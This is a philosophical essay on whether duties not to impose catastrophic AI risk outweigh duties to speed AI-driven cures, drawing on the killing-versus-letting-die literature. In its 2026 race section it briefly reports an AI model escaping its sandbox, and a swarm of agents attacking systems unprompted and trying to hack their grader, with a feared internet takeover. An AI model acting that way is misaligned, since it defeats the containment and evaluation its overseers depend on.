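# Negative duties against imposing catastrophic AI risk and positive duties to provide cures

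## The argument that avoiding AI catastrophe comes before providing cures

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, have to choose how fast the technology should advance. A faster pace may bring cures to people who would otherwise die waiting for them, but it may also raise the chance that AI kills everyone, including the sick. According to the priority argument, the duty not to endanger others comes before the duty to save them, and people who race to build AI expose others to a risk of death, whereas people who delay only fail to save them. The argument draws on a long debate in moral philosophy about killing and letting die, whose main contributors include Philippa Foot, Warren Quinn and Frances Kamm.

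In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. A writer for the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, using a slightly lower figure, thought that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of these deaths. Tens of thousands of top scientists now work on the major diseases. If AI systems could do everything those scientists do, the world could have hundreds of millions of such researchers, and a cure for cancer that might have been expected in 2200 could arrive within years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

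Readers of the Planned Obsolescence essay pointed out that human trials and manufacturing take time no matter how many researchers there are, and that many people already die of curable diseases because they cannot afford treatment. So 170,000 is best read as an upper limit on how many people could die because of a day's delay at present death rates, not as an estimate of how many would.

The fear is that the makers of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, could lose control of it. Estimates of the danger vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the main work Bostrom argues against, regard disaster as almost certain. Others think a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would be reason enough to stop.

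### The race in late 2026

AI now does part of the work of building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. That autumn, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the gain.

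Many of the people who build AI want to slow its development. In July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in August after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

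Amodei's two reasons were the acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. No one was hurt, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm, equally at odds with its makers' intentions, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

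President Donald Trump rejected the call within days. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to rivalry with China and describes Congress as too divided to act. Others want AI developed quickly because of the benefits it could bring. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause might never end because it would scare off investors.

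People who want slower AI development disagree about whether slowing is enough. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states might build AI first and that the benefits are great. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, braking a little does not help that driver, who has to stop.

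### Negative and positive duties

A negative duty is a duty not to do something to others, above all not to harm them. A driver has a negative duty not to run down a cyclist, and can always meet it by staying at home. A positive duty is a duty to do something for others, such as rescuing or curing them. Someone who finds an injured cyclist has a positive duty to call an ambulance, and can't meet it by doing nothing.

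A person can either do harm, by producing it, or allow it. Suppose a cook puts peanuts in the dinner of a guest he knows is allergic. The cook does harm. A second guest, who has an adrenaline injector in her bag, sees what is happening and keeps quiet. She allows harm, because she could have prevented it but did not produce it.

The two pairs usually correspond. Someone who does harm breaches a negative duty, and someone who allows harm breaches at most a positive one. The doctrine of doing and allowing adds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm, other things being equal. Because it compares equal harms, such as one death with one death, it leaves open what to think when the harm someone does is small and the harm someone allows is vast. The doctrine implies that the cook's conduct is harder to justify than that of the guest with the injector, but it doesn't excuse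 the guest, who behaved appallingly.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the priority argument runs as follows.

1. Negative duties not to harm are stronger than positive duties to aid.
2. Racing imposes a risk of death on other people, and so falls under a negative duty.
3. Delay only fails to aid.
4. The benefits of racing are not large enough to override the negative duty.

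Therefore delay takes precedence over racing.

"Racing" means developing ever more capable AI as fast as possible while its catastrophic risks are unresolved. The definition is deliberately narrow, so the argument does not apply to building AI slowly or building it once it is safe. A developer can therefore accept all four premises but avoid the conclusion by denying that it is racing. Amodei comes close to this. He rejects the view of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and holds that careful builders can make the risks very small.

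Premise 2 combines a factual claim, that racing raises other people's chance of dying, with a moral claim, that raising someone's chance of a harm (risk imposition) breaches the same kind of duty as inflicting the harm. The argument needs premise 4 because few defenders of negative duties think them absolute. Most accept a threshold, meaning that a person may override the duty if enough good is at stake, so the argument has to place the benefits of racing below that threshold.

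Public complaints about the race often take this form. A few days before Amodei's September essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, decided to leave the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The investor Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, grants that advanced AI will save lives but still tells its builders that humanity's future "is not yours to gamble with". He objects partly to the size of the danger, but also to who is placing the bet, and the second objection would stand even if the odds were good. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence essay made the same point about a popular comparison, in which passengers consider boarding an aircraft that its own engineers think may crash. The reader wrote that, whatever the destination, with AI everyone has to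 board whether they like it or not.

A different argument, easily confused with this one, reaches the same conclusion by comparing total expected harms. The Planned Obsolescence essayist has grandparents in their nineties and thinks faster AI may be their best hope of living more than a few years longer, but still wants to slow down because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seems too high. This judgement weighs the lives lost to delay against the danger, and would reverse if the danger proved small enough. The priority argument gives the duty to avoid catastrophe more weight than the duty to provide cures, so it could favour delay even where the expected deaths from delay somewhat exceed those from racing. It also does not depend on the interests of future generations.

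Each premise is disputed. Consequentialists deny premise 1 because they judge acts only by their outcomes, so they consider a death equally bad whether someone causes it or lets it happen. Bostrom's calculations leave the premise out, though he does not argue against it. They count a death from AI and a death from heart disease the same way, as lost years of life.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker challenges premise 2. He points out that people raise one another's risk of death every day, when they drive to work or pass on the flu in conversation, so imposing a risk cannot by itself settle the matter. People in the AI race challenge the same premise by arguing that if rivals would carry on regardless, any one company's work may add little to the danger.

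The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the writer Matthew Barnett reject premise 3, claiming that delay itself causes deaths. Bostrom and wolajacy have better grounds for denying premise 4. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for a fatal condition, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Ralston supports premise 4. He argues that specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can help medicine without the dangerous general abilities. If so, a good part of the benefit does not depend on racing.

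Rejecting some premises weakens the argument more than rejecting others. Someone who rejects either premise 1 or premise 2 has no basis in the argument for giving the danger of AI extra weight, and must go back to comparing total benefits and harms. Someone who rejects premise 3 thinks there are negative duties on both sides, one against endangering people and one against harming the sick through delay, so ranking negative duties above positive ones cannot settle the choice. Someone who rejects premise 4 can still accept the duty but considers racing a justified exception to it.

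### Four acts that "delay" can mean

So far, "delay" has meant any way of going more slowly. This covers four different acts, and premise 3 describes some more naturally than others.

A developer exercises self-restraint when it slows or stops its own work. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it would not use that model for research into making AI more capable. Häggström found this offer almost too small for words. Anthropic's rivals can continue their work during either delay. If a six-week delay somehow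 postponed every future cure by six weeks, about seven million people would die in that time at Bostrom's daily rate. One company's restraint would postpone cures by far less, because, as Amodei notes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A government or funder withdraws its support for AI work when it stops paying for the work but leaves others free to do it. Suppose a science ministry has been paying for a university laboratory's computing time, and lets the grant lapse because it thinks the laboratory's general-purpose models are too dangerous. The ministry ends its own contribution without forbidding the work, so the laboratory may look for another backer. However, the laboratory may have made plans and begun medical projects relying on the grant.

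A government that bans AI work stops other people from doing work they would otherwise have continued. Yudkowsky and Soares make the most sweeping proposal. They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. (Bostrom observes that they do seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long wait.) Amodei's legislative proposals include a much narrower ban on training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Under either ban, the government would be stopping other people's work, not just declining to help, and some of those people may be looking for cures.

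The last of the four acts is withholding a cure, which means keeping an existing treatment from people who need it after the research is over. Suppose an AI system has designed a drug for a fatal lung disease, the trials have succeeded, and doses are in a warehouse. Officials who distrust the system order the warehouse locked, and patients who were days from treatment die. In this case the drug and the patients scheduled to receive it are known, whereas in the other three nobody can yet name the treatment or say which patients it would have saved, and the treatment may never exist.

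These duties also depend on who is acting. A company that halts its own research gives up a project it was free never to start, and on most views it has no general duty to cure strangers. A government owes its citizens protection against dangers that other people create, which counts in favour of a ban. In many countries it also owes them some health care, which counts against locking the warehouse. Unlike a company, a government may use force against third parties, and if it has funded or encouraged the race, it may be partly responsible for the risk. Someone could therefore consistently approve of Anthropic's six-week delay, hesitate over a global ban and condemn the officials at the warehouse.

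## What separates killing from letting die

The priority argument relies twice on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, because it treats racing as doing harm and delay as allowing it. We can classify simple cases without a theory. The cook who put peanuts in his guest's dinner did harm, and the other guest who kept quiet allowed it. But many cases are harder. If officials lock a warehouse full of a drug and the patients waiting for it die, it is less clear whether the officials killed them or let them die. Philosophers have tried to say what the difference is.

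Everyday verbs are a poor guide to the difference between killing and letting die. People say that someone killed a houseplant by not watering it, though he did nothing to the plant. They also say that a doctor who switched off a respirator let the patient die, though she pressed the switch. Jonathan Bennett (1980) pointed out in *Morality and Consequences* that whether we say someone killed the plant depends largely on whether watering it was his job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, experiments by Cushman and colleagues in 2008 found more generally that people's moral opinion of some conduct affects whether they class it as doing or allowing. So someone who already thinks that delaying AI is monstrous will be inclined to call it killing, but their use of the word doesn't show that it is.

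### Foot's drug and gas cases

The modern debate began with Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that he may not cause intentionally. Catholic writers had used it to explain why surgeons may perform some operations that end a pregnancy and not others. Foot thought that a different distinction explained most of the cases the doctrine was meant to explain, and she used two medical cases to show this.

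In the drug case, doctors are about to give a patient the massive dose of a scarce drug that he needs to survive. Five other patients then arrive, each of whom could be saved by a fifth of that dose. Foot thinks we would feel bound to let the one man die. Yet we may not kill a man to make a serum from his body that would save several others, even though one person dies and several live in both cases. A believer in double effect can explain the difference by saying that the people who make the serum aim at a death, whereas the doctors with the drug do not.

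The gas case tests that answer because nobody in it aims at a death. Making a gas would save five hospital patients, but the process inevitably releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff cannot move. His death would be a side effect that is of no use to anyone, like the death of the man who goes without the drug, so the doctrine of double effect gives no reason to treat the two cases differently. Foot thought they surely were different, and added that the dead man's relatives would presumably win if they sued the hospital. On her account, the doctors with the scarce drug choose between aiding one person and aiding five, while a hospital that makes the gas injures one person in order to aid five.

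Foot's conclusion in the 1967 essay was cautious. She described a reluctance to cause such an injury for the sake of giving aid, and said she was not arguing that one may never kill one person to help others, whatever the balance of good and evil. She was firmer seventeen years later in *Killing and Letting Die*, where she wrote that we could not knowingly subject one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many.

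In a reply printed straight after Foot's essay, Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed with her about the drug and saw nothing wrong with giving the whole dose to the first patient. None of the other five could complain that the doctors owed it to him, since somebody who needed the drug got it. If the doctors gave it to nobody, however, all six could reproach them, because the drug was there and ready for use. Anscombe was disputing whether the doctors must save the larger number, and did not suggest that they kill the patients who go without. Applied to the locked warehouse, her reasoning about the unused drug implies that the officials wrong every patient who needed a dose, even if they kill none of them.

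The gas case is the closest early model of a cure that endangers other people. The hospital wants only to save its patients, but making the cure can harm someone who will never take it. The man in the other room has not agreed to the risk and cannot leave. People who compare AI to an aircraft that everyone has to board make the same complaint. Making the gas would save more lives than it takes, so anyone who objects must think that something besides the number of lives matters.

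Developing AI differs from making the gas in Foot's hospital in three ways. The fumes are certain to kill, whereas racing to develop AI might kill nobody. The man in the other room gains nothing from the gas, but many of the people AI endangers are ill, or will be, and AI might help them live longer. The possible loss is also far larger, since a catastrophe would kill the people AI had cured along with everyone else. A closer analogy would be a hospital where the fumes might seep into every room, including those of the five patients who need the gas. Someone could agree with Foot about her hospital and still be unsure about this one.

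Uncertainty about whether an act will cause death does not by itself turn a killing into a letting die. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a poisoner who adds small quantities of poison to her victim's meals kills him, even though there was a 20% chance that the poison would not work. Bennett thinks lower odds of death can affect what we call the act. Suppose someone opens the gate at a railway crossing, which raises your chance of being hit by a train from zero to 10%, and a train does hit you. In Bennett's view, he has not killed you, although you died because of something he did. Even so, he is not in the same position as someone who merely failed to pull you off the track.

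### Foot's four relations to a harmful sequence

Bernard Williams observed that Foot's essay was more an attempt to organise moral beliefs around the distinction between doing and allowing than an analysis of it. Foot discussed the distinction itself further in later essays. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she starts from the idea that a death results from a particular sequence of events, which is roughly what a coroner identifies when he finds that someone died of poisoning. We can then ask how a given person was related to that sequence.

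Foot recognises four relations between a person and a harmful sequence of events, which Bennett's example of a vehicle on a slope that ends in a cliff can illustrate. Someone who pushes the parked vehicle and sends it over the edge initiates the sequence. If the vehicle was already rolling but had almost stopped, and they push it again, they sustain the sequence by keeping it going when it would otherwise have ended. If a rock would have stopped the vehicle, and they kick the rock away, they enable the sequence to continue by removing an obstacle. If the rock was beside the vehicle's path, and they could have put it in the way but did not, they forbear to prevent the sequence. Foot counts initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it.

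Two rescue stories show how this works. In the first, rescuers driving a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide hear of another man in danger elsewhere. They have no time to save him, so they leave him to die. In the second, he is trapped on the narrow road ahead of them. He will be safe if they stop, but they cannot reach the five without driving over him. In both stories, one person dies and five live if the jeep keeps going. Foot thinks the rescuers may leave the man behind but may not run him over, because running him over would initiate the sequence that kills him. For the same reason, the hospital that makes the gas does harm, while the doctors who divide the scarce drug allow a disease to run its course.

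Foot admits that sequences are sometimes hard to pick out. She mentions a man who set out across the desert after one enemy had made a hole in his water barrel and a second had put salt water in it. It may be impossible to say which enemy started the sequence that killed him. She also treats diverting an existing danger as a special case. In her view, we may divert a flood towards an area where fewer people will drown, but we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people than the flood.

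Warren Quinn found a more troublesome case. A man has always fired up his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel, though he never promised to. When five friends far away need rescuing, he leaves at once and the neighbour freezes to death. Most people would say that he let the neighbour die. But the neighbour was not freezing before the man left, so it is hard to find a fatal sequence already under way that he allowed to continue. Samuel Rickless replied that there was one, made up of the worsening weather, the neighbour's vulnerability to cold and his inability to light the furnace himself. That seems right, but it raises a problem for Foot's account. If we may always redescribe a failure to help as the continuation of some earlier danger, then we are first deciding that the man did no harm, because he merely failed to help, and then choosing a sequence to fit, so we cannot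 use the sequence to find out whether he did harm.

### Quinn's test of action and inaction

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) proposed treating the difference between action and inaction as basic. On his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent does harm when his most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm when that contribution is an inaction. If he contributes in more than one way, one contribution is more direct than a second if the second helps to explain the harm only by explaining the first.

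*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Fiona Woollard's survey of the debate, illustrates this with an example. A mountain rescue worker is taking two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. She drives on, and the boulder kills him. Driving is an action, but it explains Charlie's death only by explaining why she didn't stop to free him. Her most direct contribution to his death is therefore not freeing him, so she allows it. If the boulder had been blocking the road and she had pushed it towards Charlie to get past, her most direct contribution would have been the push.

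Quinn made an exception for some people who do nothing. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to rescue some drowning people, and you see a man tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it crush him because you want to reach your destination. Quinn holds that you kill this man, because you want the train to go forward and so its action counts as yours. If you had left the brake alone for some unrelated reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping the train, you would only have let him die. By the same reasoning, a company that could shut down a dangerous AI system but leaves it running because it wants the results looks more like the passenger who wants the train to keep going than like a bystander.

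Quinn says little about what makes something an action, which weakens his account. Everyone agrees that pushing a boulder is an action and that failing to help is not, but pushing the boulder could also be described as not leaving it where it was, and Quinn offers no principle to rule that description out. His account sorts familiar cases correctly, but mostly because readers already know which of them involve doing something.

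### Bennett's test of possible movements

Bennett wanted a test that anyone could apply without relying on moral opinions or a feel for English. He asked whether a harm happened because of something a person did or something the person did not do, and he tried to answer by considering the ways the person could have moved.

Bennett's distinction depends on what proportion of the ways a person could have moved at the relevant time, including keeping still, would have led to the harm. If only a small proportion would have, the person was "positively instrumental" in the harm, and it happened because of what he did. If nearly all would have, he was "negatively instrumental", and it happened because of what he did not do. For example, someone who kicks a rock out of the path of a rolling vehicle is positively instrumental in its destruction, because few of the movements open to him would have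 led to it. Someone who fails to put a rock there is negatively instrumental, because almost any movement he could have made would have let the vehicle keep rolling.

There are infinitely many possible movements on each side, so Bennett could not count them. Instead, he compared equally specific descriptions. "Drifting north-east at about 5 miles an hour" is as specific as "drifting south-west at about 7 miles an hour", as long as both have the same margins of error. A few dozen fairly specific descriptions would cover all the ways of dislodging the rock. We can match each of them with an equally specific near miss, such as a kick in a slightly different direction. Together, the near misses take up as much of the range of possible movements as the movements that dislodge the rock. But the near misses are only a tiny fraction of the movements that leave the rock where it is, so the movements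 that dislodge it take up a very small part of the range.

Quinn and Bennett agree with Foot about most of the vehicle examples but disagree with her about the man who kicks the rock away. Foot holds that he allows the destruction because he enables it, but he also performs an action, and few other movements would have had the same result.

The best-known objection to Bennett's test uses two cases in which keeping still has unusual effects. In the first, which Bennett invented and Quinn adapted, Henry is in a room where fine metallic dust hangs in the air. If he keeps completely still, the dust will settle and close an electric circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement will keep the circuit open. Because keeping still is the only thing Henry could do that leads to Bill's death, he does harm on Bennett's test, though most people would say that he lets Bill die. In Quinn's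 other case, a motion detector replaces the dust, so any movement sets off the explosion and keeping still prevents it. Nearly everything Henry could do now leads to Bill's death, so if he waves an arm, he merely allows the death on Bennett's test, though almost everyone would say that he has killed Bill.

Bennett was not surprised by the result in the dust case. He granted that Henry "lets the dust fall", and took this to show that the everyday notion of letting something happen differs from the distinction he wanted to draw. He later added an example in which keeping still plainly does harm. One person finds himself sitting on another's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves. If he stays where he is, he kills her, so people are wrong to assume that someone who keeps still can only allow harm. Bennett suggested that people make this assumption because in ordinary life keeping still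 is almost never the only way to produce a particular result.

The example of the woman suffocating makes Bennett's verdict on the dust easier to accept. It doesn't help with the motion detector, where he has to say that a man who sets off a bomb by waving his arm allows the explosion. Bennett never conceded that the standard objection discredited his analysis, and perhaps it doesn't if he only wanted a clear distinction between two kinds of fact about behaviour. But the priority argument needs a distinction that also counts setting off a bomb as something a person does to others.

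Frances Howard-Snyder found another difficulty with Bennett's test. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor dead while a second assassin, Baxter, watches, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Almost anything Sassan could have done would have left Victor dead, so on Bennett's test Sassan merely allows the death, even though his bullet killed Victor. The survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces the error to the assumption that a person who does harm must make the difference to whether it occurs. If that assumption is false, AI developers cannot show that they do no harm just by pointing out that a rival would have done the same.

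### Woollard's repair of Foot's account

In *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, Woollard (2008) returned to Foot's idea and tried to say what initiating and sustaining have in common. Woollard shows that a person can do harm even when the victim was already under threat, which critics had taken Foot to deny. In one of her examples, a heavy rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork, where a man is trapped in one branch and the other is empty. Jones pushes the rock into the man's branch, and it crushes him. Jones does harm, even though the man was in danger before Jones acted.

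The threat must also be of the same harm. Woollard borrows an example from Shelly Kagan, in which a king saves his queen from choking while stabbing her in the thigh. The queen is better off overall, because she was in danger of something much worse than a flesh wound, but he still inflicted the wound. By the same reasoning, a man who fatally shoots a terminal cancer patient kills her rather than merely letting her die, even if the cancer would have killed her the next day.

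Woollard argues that the distinction depends on whether the person's conduct is part of the sequence that actually led to the harm. Jones's push is part of the sequence that crushes the man in the tunnel, and Sassan's shot is part of the one that kills Victor. When someone fails to put a rock in front of a rolling vehicle, we can describe everything that happens to the vehicle without mentioning him. His failure is a condition of the crash but not part of the sequence. The same is true of the man who left his neighbour's furnace unlit. Whether or not the danger existed before he left, the sequence runs from the cold to the neighbour's death, and the man's absence is only one of the conditions that allowed it to continue.

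This leaves the question of which conditions belong to a sequence, which Woollard admitted in 2008 she had only begun to answer. She suggested that facts about what someone did not do, or about what was not there, are normally mere conditions. She made an exception for removing a barrier that is in use against the danger and belongs to someone else, such as a safety net that another person has put out. Her later work, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes substantial facts, which are suited to being part of a sequence, from non-substantial ones, which normally are not. A person does harm if a complete chain of substantial facts leads from him to the victim. The gas case has such a chain, because the staff make the gas, the fumes spread into the next room and the patient there breathes them in. In the drug case, no such chain runs from the doctors to the man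 who dies of his disease.

Of the accounts discussed here, Woollard's fits the examples best. On her account, Sassan kills Victor, Henry kills Bill when he sets off the motion detector, and the man with the furnace lets his neighbour die. But to get these results, it has to bring in ownership. Whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm depends partly on whose barrier it was, which is the sort of question Bennett wanted to settle separately. People who disagree about who is entitled to a drug, or to a laboratory's computers, may therefore disagree about whether taking them away does harm, even when they agree about what physically happened.

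### Not acting and allowing

The distinction between doing and allowing harm often coincides with the distinction between acting and not acting, but the two are not the same. Foot illustrated this in 1967 with an actor who fails to turn up for a performance. Although he does nothing, she says that he will generally spoil the performance rather than allow someone or something else to spoil it. Woollard reads this as a case in which an omission starts a very short sequence of events.

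In an example of Bennett's, a person acts and yet seems only to allow harm. An African village is about to lose its water because of dams upstream, and a tenth of Bennett's income would pay for a well. In one version, he does not send the money. In the other, his accountant, who has power of attorney, has misunderstood his wishes and is about to sign the money over, so Bennett telephones and tells him not to. The call is an action, and without it the village would have had its well. Bennett assumed that nobody would see any moral significance in the difference between making the call and never sending the money.

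He concluded that it doesn't matter morally whether a harm results from what someone did or from what he didn't do. Woollard concludes instead that cancelling one's own payment is an action that allows harm. On Quinn's account, as it stands, the man who telephones to cancel his payment does harm to the villagers, because his most direct contribution to their plight is an action. Quinn saw that withdrawing help might need special treatment, but never explained what that treatment would be.

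In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot argues that whether someone acts is not what separates killing from letting die. She imagines a respirator that has to be turned on again each morning. Doctors could end treatment by leaving it off, whereas they have to turn an ordinary respirator off, and she thinks the moral problems would be the same. A science ministry can likewise end a laboratory's grant by writing to cancel it or by not writing to renew it. If only the cancellation counted as harming patients, a ministry could avoid doing harm just by making all its grants expire every year.

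## Why doing harm is held to be harder to justify

Premise 1 of the priority argument states that negative duties not to harm are stronger than positive duties to aid. This fits most people's reactions to particular cases, such as the view that rescuers in a jeep may leave one man to die to reach five others, but may not drive over him to get there. These reactions are only the start of a defence, because many people can share a mistake. Foot explained them by saying that our rights against interference are stronger than our rights to goods and services. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, the second half of her survey, Woollard agrees with Foot about the rights but thinks that this claim needs a defence too. Someone who doubts that running the man over is worse than leaving him will also doubt that his right not to be run over outranks his right to rescue.

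### Quinn's argument from authority over one's body

Quinn tried to explain why rights against harm are stronger than rights to aid. He did so by ruling out the alternatives, that rights to aid are stronger or that the two are equal.

If rights to aid were stronger than rights against harm, we could kill two people when that was the only way to save one. But the two would then be in danger of death, so they too would have a right to rescue, and their rights together would outweigh the one person's. The ranking would therefore imply that we should both kill them and save them from us. Woollard thinks that Alan Strudler and David Wasserman have criticised this step ably. The step matters little, though, since hardly anyone believes that rights to aid are stronger.

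If rights to aid were as strong as rights against harm, whether the rescuers could drive over the man in the road would depend only on who stood to lose more. They could crush him to save five people from drowning. They would have to stop if they were on their way to save one person's leg, but only because a death is worse than the loss of a leg. The man's objection would not matter in either case. Quinn concluded that such a man would have "no real say at all" over his body, which would in effect belong to the community (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If his body is his own, his say over it must sometimes override the greater needs of others, so rights against harm must be stronger than rights to aid.

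This also explains why consent matters. The rescuers don't violate the man's right if he tells them to drive over him. If the damage to his body were the only thing wrong with running him over, his permission would make no difference.

Suppose an AI developer could show that its work would save more years of life than it put at risk. On the view Quinn rejects, the people it endangered could object only by disputing the figures. Ralston's complaint that humanity's future is not the developers' to gamble with assumes that people have a say regardless of the figures. Quinn's examples involve certain death, however, so giving people a say over a small chance of dying requires a further argument.

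Frances Howard-Snyder argued in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Quinn left a gap, because his argument shows at most that some rights must take precedence over others. We could rank children's rights above adults' rights, or rights concerning the upper half of the body above rights concerning the lower half. Either ranking would give some people an area in which their wishes defeat the greater needs of others. Both are silly, but Quinn's argument supports them about as well as it supports ranking rights against harm above rights to help. He needed to show why harming people, unlike not helping them, threatens their authority over their own bodies.

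### Woollard on imposition and ownership

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, finds what Quinn needed in the idea of imposition, which happens when one person's conduct or needs intrude on what belongs to another. In her main example, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital at once. He sees a boulder rolling towards Victor, who can't get out of its way. Bob could stop it with his car, but then he would reach the hospital too late. Most people think he may drive on. In another version, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Most people think he may not do this, even though in both versions Bob can survive only if Victor dies.

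When Bob pushes the boulder, a chain of events runs from his action to Victor's body. Woollard calls this causal imposition. If morality required Bob to stop the boulder with his car, he would have to put his car and, in this case, his life at the service of Victor's needs, which she calls normative imposition. The doctrine of doing and allowing protects people against both by forbidding Bob to push the boulder and permitting him to drive on.

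Woollard argues that nothing can belong to a person without both protections. If other people may drive a woman's car away or take it apart whenever they need to, the car is shared rather than hers. The same is true if she has to check whether anybody needs it more before she drives to work, an example Blair (2015) quotes in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, his review of Woollard's later book. But a person's authority over her own things doesn't extend to the weather or to other people's belongings. A man soaked in a sudden rainstorm has suffered no intrusion, even if someone next to him has a spare umbrella.

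This gives Woollard an answer to Howard-Snyder. If only rights concerning the upper half of the body took precedence, a person's legs would be at the disposal of anyone who needed them enough. The ranking protects everything that belongs to him only if it is based on the difference between intruding on him and declining to serve him.

The protection is not absolute. Woollard grants that a car's owner may have to drive a heart attack victim to hospital even if this badly damages the car, and that we may talk without asking permission to cause tiny vibrations in one another's eardrums. But she insists that a person's authority must still count for something in an emergency, since otherwise it would exist in name only. Her book also defends substantial duties to aid. According to Blair, she thinks that people in an emergency must sometimes make large sacrifices to save strangers, and that everyone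 who can should contribute regularly towards continuing needs such as poverty. An AI company could therefore accept premise 1 for Woollard's reasons and still have substantial duties to help the sick.

A critic can ask why we should think that our bodies belong to us in this demanding sense. Woollard considers a rival relation, belonging*, which is like belonging but neutral between doing and allowing. Someone who thinks that our bodies only belong* to us doesn't need the doctrine. She regards a person's body as the clearest example of something that is genuinely theirs, and most people would agree. But her argument relies on what we would have to give up if we rejected premise 1, and some philosophers are willing to give it up.

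### Inviolability

Kamm has a different explanation of why we may not kill one person to save several. In Voorhoeve's interview *Frances Kamm* (2009), she discusses an old puzzle about rights. If it matters so much that nobody is murdered, why may we not kill one person when this is the only way to prevent five murders?

Some philosophers answered that each of us has a special reason not to be the killer. Kamm tested this with the case of a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people and can stop it only by killing somebody else. If he does, he will have killed one person rather than five, yet she thinks he may not do it. She therefore looked for an explanation in the victims rather than the agent. If he were permitted to kill the one, then everybody, including the five, would be someone whom others may kill for the greater good. Forbidding it means that the five will suffer a terrible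 wrong, but they remain people whom nobody may treat in that way. Kamm calls this status inviolability and thinks it is part of what a person is worth.

Shelly Kagan objected that the more inviolable we are, the less others may do to save us, and that how much others should do to save a person is also a sign of that person's worth. Kamm replied that we should measure this by what one person ought to give up, short of life, to save one other. How many people we would kill to save a thousand depends on the size of the group, she argued, much as someone might sacrifice a valuable jug for a large enough pile of knick-knacks without thinking highly of any of them. Voorhoeve answered, and this seems right, that we could still learn something about the value of each knick-knack from the number it took. People waiting for a cure form a very large group, and they can fairly ask why a rule that limits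 what others may do for them shows more respect for persons than one that doesn't.

### Kamm's two properties of letting die

Kamm also points to two properties that letting die always has and killing usually lacks. When an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only life that he would have had through her help at that time, and the alternative is to interfere with her by requiring her to help. Kamm thinks these properties matter because a person has a stronger claim, against a given agent, to what he has independently of that agent's current efforts.

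A driver might swerve into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian, or to save a pedestrian from some other danger. She may suffer the same loss either way. But in the first case she accepts it to avoid intruding on someone else, whereas in the second she gives up something of her own for a person she has not threatened.

A healthy thirty-year-old teacher who dies in an AI catastrophe would otherwise have lived for decades without any help from the company that built the system. If regulators had stopped the company, they would have interfered with it only to prevent it from intruding on her. On Kamm's account, her death resembles a killing, provided we can attribute the system's actions to the company.

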